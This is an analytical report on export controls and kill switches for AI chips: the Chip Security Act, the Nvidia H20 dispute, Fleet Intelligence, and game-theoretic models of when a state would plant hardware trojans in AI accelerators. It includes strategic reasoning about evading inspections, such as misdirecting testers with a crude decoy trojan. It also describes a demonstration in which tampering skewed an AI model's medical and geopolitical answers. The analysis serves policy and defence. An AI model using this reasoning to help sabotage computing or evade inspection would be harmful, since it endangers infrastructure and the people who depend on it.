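| Usage limit | Allows only a set amount or kind of work | Yes, when the chip reaches the limit |
| Geofencing | Combines a location check with a restriction on use in the wrong place | Yes |
| Shutdown | Stops the chip on command or when permission runs out | Yes |

The simplest electronic location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres away (a derived figure). The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for legislation on these checks, says they could place a chip within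 about 50 miles and would need only a software update.

Petrie's allowance limits usage and also serves as a shutdown, since the authoriser can stop a chip by refusing the next licence. With a location check, a government can learn that a chip is missing, and then has to decide what to do about it.

### The dispute over the H20

China conflated these controls in its accusation against Nvidia. Washington restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and submit documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence from an H20.

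Lawmakers had indeed made these calls. A U.S. Senate bill introduced that May would have required officials to consider a second set of chip requirements, to follow the initial location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says these could have included reducing a chip's performance or adding a kill switch. But a proposal for future exports is not evidence that chips Nvidia had already designed and sold contained a hidden function.

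Nvidia denied the accusation at once. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's GPUs have no such functions and should never have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a flaw that the owner couldn't remove and hackers could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned the programme.

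Reber's objection is strongest against a secret control that depends on a single weak point in the chip. Petrie's design is public and has thousands of separate blocks, but the objection still partly applies, because anyone who stole the authoriser's key could license every chip that relied on it.

Reber's denial could not settle the dispute either, because Nvidia can't vouch for the foundry's work without comparing the finished chips with their layout file, and Chinese inspectors don't have that file.

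### What the Chip Security Act would require

The legislation that worried Beijing became milder over the following year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the day before. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for decades, so the Act was very likely to become law.

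The House sponsor, Bill Huizenga (2026), set out a detailed version of the bill on 28 June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final wording could differ, although Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little in the last negotiations. Under the June text, the Commerce Department has a year from the Act becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism must show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

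Commerce could choose among several methods:

- regular inspections or stock checks at the customer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips
- location checks that measure a signal's travel time
- other methods that give similar confidence

The Act therefore doesn't require electronic tracking. Commerce may set different rules for different regions and companies, and may waive the requirements under certain conditions if they would harm American competitiveness and national security. It is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. A smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. She also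 notes that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes.

The requirements should cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

#### Whether it mandates a kill switch

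The June text specifies that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an earlier draft dated four weeks after China summoned Nvidia, contains a similar clause.

The Act doesn't ban kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it explicitly forbids them. It doesn't tell officials to require the switches, but they may still be free to do so under another law, and the June text preserves the department's other powers over exports. It also doesn't stop a company from adding a switch voluntarily. A suspicious buyer would notice that the clause only offers reassurance about Congress's present intentions.

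The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need hardware changes, or to apply the rules to a foundry that only manufactures another company's design. It would therefore give TSMC no reason to add circuits to Nvidia's chips. It also wouldn't help detect a trojan added at the foundry, because a chip can be in the right place and still contain one.

### Fleet Intelligence

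Nvidia introduced its own tracking requirements before the Act became law. In March 2026 its trade association had called the Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

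On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia will also check some sites in person after delivery. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, a small fraction of those in service.

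Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's servers and sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. It can read data from the chips but not change their settings, and its code is open for others to inspect, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It is therefore a location and identity check with no announced ability to shut anything down. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It also hasn't said what will happen to companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

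Reber wrote in 2025 that optional software controlled by the user is not a backdoor. The new rule makes that distinction harder to apply, because customers know about Fleet Intelligence, but many foreign cloud companies will no longer be able to opt out of it. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet, so Washington has a separate rule on remote access.

### Declared and hidden mechanisms compared

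The table compares a publicly declared off-switch in exported chips, similar to Petrie's, with a fleet-wide trojan.

| | Declared off-switch | Hidden trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility as a threat | High, because the state can demonstrate it | Low, because proof helps the victim remove it |
| Survival after disclosure | Good in chips already sold, if the design is sound | Poor, once owners isolate or replace the chips |
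| Lost sales | Begin as soon as buyers learn of it | None until exposure, then possibly very large |
| Legal standing | Having it can be lawful, but using it may not be | Poor from the start |
| Seizure by a third party | Possible through the keys or the licensing service | Possible if someone learns the trigger |

**Credibility.** The body that issues chip licences could show that the shutdown mechanism works by letting a test chip's licence run out in front of foreign engineers, who would learn little that helped them break the system. Rivals would then know the switch exists, though they could still doubt that a government would use it.

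**Lost sales.** Buyers who dislike a declared switch can turn to another supplier, build their own chips or stockpile older ones without it. China would probably do all three. A trojan costs no sales while it stays secret, so its expected cost depends on the chance of discovery. As an illustration, suppose a declared switch reduces sales by 5 per cent a year for four years, a total of 20 per cent of one year's sales, and exposure of a trojan would cost a full year's sales. The trojan is then cheaper only if its chance of discovery over the four years is below 20 per cent. The earlier working estimate of 8 to 48 per cent includes values above and below that threshold.

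The comparison also depends on which country's companies lose sales. The United States would bear much of the loss from a declared shutdown switch in Nvidia's chips, but Beijing would bear little of the loss from a trojan planted through TSMC.

**Legal standing.** A switch that the buyer accepts as a condition of sale is hardly a hidden function, so it would not breach the UN norm against hidden functions. The legality of using it would depend largely on the scale and effects of the shutdown. Withholding licences from a smuggler's warehouse would look like enforcement of export law, but withholding them from a country's hospitals during a war could look like an attack, even if the buyer had agreed to the switch.

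Petrie warns that a thief could use stolen keys to unlock every chip that depended on them, and that an attacker who destroyed all copies of the keys would permanently disable those chips. He proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use of the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys. He would also make licences last for days, so that a broken network connection didn't stop a data centre at once.

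Those precautions would not cover every wartime failure. In Petrie's main design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. A data centre that lost both its electricity and its outside connection could restore power and still have no working chips until new licences arrived.

ASML's reported switch carries a similar risk on a smaller scale. An intruder who gained control of it could stop TSMC's production in peacetime, although ASML and TSMC engineers would then be free to restart the machines.

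### Whether declared controls reduce the need for a trojan

An openly declared off-switch could largely replace a trojan for the United States. Washington has legal authority over Nvidia, so it could require the switch in exported chips but not in those sold at home. This would reach roughly the same Chinese data centres as a trojan in exported chips, and the threat would be more credible, without the risk of a scandal on discovery. A trojan's main advantage would be surprise. Neither mechanism could reach the growing share of China's computing that runs on Chinese chips.

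China can't require Nvidia to build in a shutdown switch that Beijing controls, so American controls on exported chips would do nothing to reduce China's reason to plant a trojan. They could even give China an easier target if American data centres used the same licensing system. By destroying the keys or disrupting the service for long enough, China could get much of the effect of a fleet-wide trojan without tampering with the chips. The Chip Security Act avoids this danger, since it requires no switch and doesn't apply to chips in the United States. An international agreement that licensed all advanced chips would have to deal with it.

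Taiwan has little use for either declared shutdown mechanisms or hidden trojans in its customers' chips, because the threat that its plants will stop working already gives it a deterrent.

Declared controls also affect how much buyers suspect hidden ones. A published design and open software let buyers check what a control is supposed to do, but not whether the silicon contains anything else. A suspicious buyer can infer from the controls that Washington wants some power over exported chips and that Nvidia may have to cooperate. In the H20 dispute, proposals for location checks were enough to prompt China's regulator to raise the possibility of remote shutdown, though Beijing also had commercial reasons to do so.

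A declared off-switch would probably create more suspicion than a location check, and it would also make a trojan harder to recognise. Inspectors can treat any circuit that stops a chip as a warning sign if the chip isn't supposed to have a shutdown function, but in a chip with 10,000 authorised security blocks, they would have to check that every block matched the published design. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. If Nvidia let foreign laboratories take part in these checks, buyers would have better evidence than a company's denial, and the laboratories might find a trojan that neither Nvidia nor Washington knew about.

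## Combining the estimates: when the attack would pay

On this balance, the net value of a trojan is q(V − Bu − au·Lu) − d(Bd + ad·Ld) − C. Nobody has measured these terms for a real chip, so every input in the worked cases is illustrative. A value of 100 represents what a state would gain by disabling most of a rival's AI computing. The inputs describe a state such as China, which would have to reach the chips through a foreign supplier.

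### Peace, war, one laboratory and an AI race

Suppose that in peacetime V is 100, which corresponds to setting the rival back by roughly a year. The attacker loses 40 through blowback (Bu), because some of its own computing and trade depend on the same chips. It also faces an 80 per cent chance of blame and a penalty of 100 if blamed, so au·Lu is 80. Using the trojan would therefore leave the attacker 20 worse off, and a rational attacker would not use it. The trojan then has no value as a weapon, but there is still a risk that someone will find it.

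If a war is already under way, trade between the two sides has mostly stopped, and the victim is already retaliating in many of the ways it can. Suppose Bu falls to 10 and au·Lu to 8. Using the trojan then gains the attacker 100 − 10 − 8 = 82. V stays at 100 to isolate the effect of the lower penalties, although a kill switch would probably be worth more in a war.

Discovery beforehand costs the attacker 60. That is blowback (Bd) of 30 from distrust of its own chips, plus a 50 per cent chance (ad) of a penalty (Ld) of 60. Before the cost of implanting, C, the campaign pays only if

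82q > 60d, or d < 1.37q

With q = 0.3 and d = 0.6, the attacker loses 11.4. With q = 0.6 and d = 0.2, it gains 37.2.

The table adds two cases, a selective implant in one laboratory's chips and a fleet-wide trojan in a close AI race. The last column gives the highest ratio of d to q at which planting is worthwhile, ignoring the cost of implanting.

| Case | V | Bu | au·Lu | Gain from use | Cost of discovery | Highest d/q |
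|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 100 | 40 | 80 | −20 | 60 | Never pays |
| War under way | 100 | 10 | 8 | 82 | 60 | 1.37 |
| Selective implant, one laboratory | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| AI race, a few months are decisive | 200 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| AI race, the rival re-equips quickly | 60 | 40 | 80 | −60 | 60 | Never pays |

The attacker gains little from the selective implant but doesn't have to wait for a war to use it. With q = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the gain is 3 before subtracting the implanting cost, C, so even a modest C could cancel it.

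In the AI race, the attacker faces peacetime penalties, so V must exceed 120 before using the trojan makes sense. V might be that high if a delay of a few months decided which country became dominant. But it would be much lower if the targeted government could re-equip its leading developers with one quarter's output of clean chips.

### Which inputs change the sign

In the war case with q and d both at 0.4, the net value is 8.8 before implanting costs. The table changes one input at a time from this baseline to show which estimates matter most.

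| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Net value across the range | Sign changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, chance of successful use | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 | −15.8 to 25.2 | 0.29 |
| d, chance of earlier discovery | 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 28.0 to 4.0 | 0.55 |
| V, gain from use | 100 | 50 to 150 | −11.2 to 28.8 | 78 |
| Bu, blowback after use | 10 | 0 to 20 | 12.8 to 4.8 | 32 |
| au·Lu, expected penalty after use | 8 | 4 to 80 | 10.4 to −20.0 | 30 |
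| Bd, blowback after discovery | 30 | 10 to 150 | 16.8 to −39.2 | 52 |
| ad, chance of blame after discovery | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 18.4 to −3.2 | 0.87 |
| Ld, penalty if blamed after discovery | 60 | 20 to 100 | 16.8 to 0.8 | 104 |

Any one of q, V, au·Lu and Bd can turn the gain into a loss within these ranges. The chance of blame after discovery can do so only if blame is nearly certain.

V doesn't have to fall far. If the gain is proportional to the share of computing affected, and computing keeps growing at its current rate, V would fall from 100 to 78 about three months after clean chips took over production. The expected penalty after use would exceed 30 if the attack greatly widened a war that both sides had kept limited.

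The high end of Bd represents an attacker like Taiwan or the United States, which has much more to lose from a scandal over these chips. With Bd at 150 and the other inputs unchanged, the trojan is worth planting only if it is less than about half as likely to be discovered as to be used.

The chance of discovery, d, seems to matter little in the table only because the table assumes a high q. If war has a 5 per cent chance each year and the chips are useful for four years, q is about 0.18. The expected net gain then becomes negative when d rises above 0.25, well inside the working range of 0.08 to 0.48. Better inspection could therefore be enough to make the attack a net loss.

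### Planting before the case is known

An attacker has to decide whether to plant the trojan before it knows if there will be a war, the case in which the table favours an attack. It has to alter the masks before the chips go into production, and it may take another year or two for enough altered chips to reach the rival's data centres. By then the crisis that prompted the plan may be over, or the rival may have switched to another designer. Even if the attacker then decides not to use the trojan, it can't recall the chips.

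Suppose the attacker would use the trojan only in a war, which has a chance h of starting each year, and that inspectors find an unused trojan at a yearly rate r. If both chances stay constant and the trojan works when used, planting pays before implanting costs only if

h > r / (r + 1.37)

The number of years the chips stay in service cancels out, because a longer wait gives more time for both war and discovery. For the attack to be worthwhile, the yearly chance of war must be above 1.4 per cent at a discovery rate of 2 per cent, and above about 10 per cent at a discovery rate of 15 per cent. For an attacker with a Bd of 150, the thresholds rise to about 4 and 25 per cent. All four thresholds roughly double if the trojan has only an even chance of working.

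A 2 per cent yearly chance of war is therefore just too low to justify planting even a well-hidden trojan with a 3 per cent discovery rate, but a 5 per cent chance would justify it. Nobody can estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan precisely enough to tell those two cases apart, though a government that expects to start the war knows more about that probability than its victim does.

A trojan with a preset date is a much worse bet because it would go off even in peacetime. The attacker would gain 82 if it were at war on that date and lose 20 if it weren't, so it would need about a 20 per cent chance of war to break even on use.

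### The testing game

Charles Kamhoua, Manuel Rodriguez and Kevin Kwiat modelled testing for trojans as a game between an attacker and a tester in 2014. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024), which reviews later games of this kind, credits Kamhoua and colleagues with the first. The attacker, a malicious manufacturer or designer, inserts one of several classes of trojan, and the tester has the resources to test for only some of them. If the tester checks for the right class, the attacker pays a fine. Otherwise, the trojan does its damage. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

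In *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017) worked through a version of the game with four classes of trojan, a tester who can check two at a time, and a fine of 8. Each side would exploit any predictable choice by the other, so in equilibrium both choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can do better by changing only its own. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's inputs.

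| Damage if missed | Attacker inserts it | Tester checks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% of the time | 35% of the time |
| 2 | 29% | 42% |
| 4 | 24% | 52% |
| 12 | 15% | 71% |

The attacker uses the most harmful trojan least often because the tester looks for it most often. On average, the attacker loses about 2.2 per round.

Both simple alternatives leave the tester worse off (derived figures). If it always checks for the two most harmful classes, the attacker inserts the one that does 2 units of damage and never gets caught. If it picks two classes with equal probability, the attacker inserts the most harmful one and also gains 2 units on average (half of 12 minus half of 8). Inspectors should therefore choose their tests unpredictably but check more often for the trojans that would do the most harm.

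Electronic Design's *Simulation for strategic hardware Trojans testing* (2018), which Kwiat co-wrote, explains why predictable tests are a practical problem. Testing even a moderately complex chip exhaustively would take hundreds of years, so manufacturers use software to pick a short list of tests that catches ordinary defects. An attacker who knows the software can work out which tests the chip will face. A buyer of accelerators could therefore keep secret, until after delivery, which chips and which areas of them it will examine.

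#### How large the fine must be

In the example by Saad and colleagues, the attacker wins on average if the fine is below about 3 and loses if it is higher. But their attacker has to insert something, even when it expects to lose. Brahma, Njilla and Nan, in *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*, let the attacker stay out. In their version with a limited testing budget, it does so if the tester checks for every class with a probability above

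(B + V) / (F + V)

where F is the fine, V the damage from that class and B the buyer's benefit from a clean chip. With an illustrative F of 100, V of 40 and B of 10, the tester must check for that class more than 36 per cent of the time. A larger fine lowers the required probability, so punishment can partly replace testing. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Survivability Through Optimizing Resilient Mechanisms (STORM)* (2017), which summarises the original work by Kamhoua and colleagues, likewise concludes that enough testing and large enough fines can deter an attacker altogether.

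#### What the game leaves out for states

In the game, the attacker is the manufacturer that sold the chip, so the buyer knows whom to fine. A state that works through an insider may never face the penalty. If the state has a 36 per cent chance of being blamed, a fine of 8 comes to only 2.9 on average, just below the break-even fine, so weak attribution can undo the deterrent effect of good testing.

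The tests in Saad and colleagues' version always work if they target the right class, but imaging of current accelerators is much less reliable. Real attackers can also learn from repeated inspections. *The Seeker's Dilemma* describes a later game in which the tester studies the attacker's habits before the real contest, which gives the attacker a reason to "play dumb" at first. A state might let inspectors find a crude trojan so that they would look for the wrong thing afterwards.

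The zero-sum assumption fits states badly as well, because blowback can make both sides lose. The game also leaves out wars, years of waiting and other suppliers. It is useful for planning inspections, but it can't predict whether a state would plant a trojan.

### Cheaper means to the same end

A state may prefer another method even if a trojan has a positive net value. In Eclypsium's October 2026 demonstration, tampering made an AI model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The user saw no sign that anything was wrong, according to Scripps News.

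The attack required network access and worked only with certain protections switched off, but it didn't require altered silicon. Two independent hardware experts found the results credible. Nvidia said the industry already knew about everything in the scenarios, which suggests states know about such attacks too. Eclypsium thinks China, Russia and the United States could all carry them out.

Attackers who only want to cause disruption may also find exposed machines. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers with an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. A flaw in the tool, which Nvidia has since fixed, could have let outsiders crash it and perhaps disrupt AI work on the same machines. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations, but their hardware was worth only about $100 million, roughly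 a ten-thousandth of what buyers were on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

For an attack on one laboratory, an intrusion of this general kind is probably a better choice than a chip implant. The selective implant gained 3 before implanting costs. Suppose an intrusion would gain the same 10 if it worked but had half the chance of success, 0.25. The loss from discovery might be just 2, because the victim could repair its systems without distrusting every chip from a global supplier. If the chance of discovery is still 0.2, the intrusion is worth 2.1 before the cost of carrying it out. The implant is then better only if it costs less than 0.9 more to carry out, which is unlikely for an operation that has to recruit people inside a chip company years in advance.

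A state might still prefer silicon in a few situations:

- It needs to stop thousands of separately owned sites within hours, before their operators can warn one another.
- The most important machines have no outside connection that an intruder could use. The trojan would then need an internal trigger, with the loss of control that involves.
- The rival repairs software flaws so quickly that the attacker can't count on having a working one when the war starts.

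All three fit a major war much better than they fit theft or peacetime sabotage. Even in a war, the attacker should compare the trojan with attacks on power, cooling or communications, which it may be preparing anyway. The trojan's benefit is only the computing it would disable beyond what those attacks would.

### Why a state might plant one anyway

The agency that plants a trojan may not bear the consequences if it is discovered. The NSA staff who tampered with a Cisco parcel weren't accountable for Cisco's sales in China. In the earlier losing war case, with q = 0.3 and d = 0.6, an agency that ignored the blowback on its country's firms and data centres would count only the expected penalty of 30 and see a gain of 6.6, while the state as a whole would lose 11.4. A leader who heard only from that agency might approve the plan.

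Planners may also overestimate their own secrecy. The trojan's designers are best placed to estimate d, but they can't ask outside experts to search for the trojan without telling them what to look for. If they put d at 0.2 when it is really 0.6, the same plan appears to gain 12.6.

People also misjudge probabilities in more general ways. Saad and colleagues applied prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, to the testing game. Experiments show that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which Saad and colleagues represent with the formula

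w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here p is the true probability, w(p) is the weight a person gives it, and α is 1 for a fully rational person and lower for a more biased one. With α at 0.5 for both players, the tester concentrated too heavily on the most harmful trojans, and its average gain fell by 30 per cent. The fine needed to break even rose from about 3 to 4. But when the attacker was far more biased than the tester, it kept inserting the most harmful trojan, and the tester caught it every time. These results come from simulations with invented payoffs, and they don't show how officials would behave.

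In the war case, the same formula makes a trojan look better than it is. If the annual chance is 2 per cent for war and 3 per cent for discovery, q is about 7 per cent and d about 11 per cent over four years. With α at 0.5, they feel like 20 and 23 per cent. The plan then appears to gain nearly 3 when it actually loses about 0.5, because the formula raises the smaller probability by more.

A state may also fear losing its access, for example because an insider is about to change jobs or a foundry is introducing stricter checks on its masks. Officials who think they will never get another chance may plant the trojan now and decide later whether it is worth having. That is a mistake if the trojan's expected value is negative, since planting nothing has an expected value of zero.

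Once a state has planted a trojan, the same fear of discovery can lead it to attack in peacetime, even if it makes no error of judgement. With the inputs above, the attacker loses 20 by using the trojan in peacetime and 60 if the trojan is discovered. Ignoring the chance of a later war, an attacker that put the chance of discovery above one in three would lose less by using the trojan at once. A laboratory that finds a trojan should therefore help the owners of the most important machines isolate them before it publishes anything.
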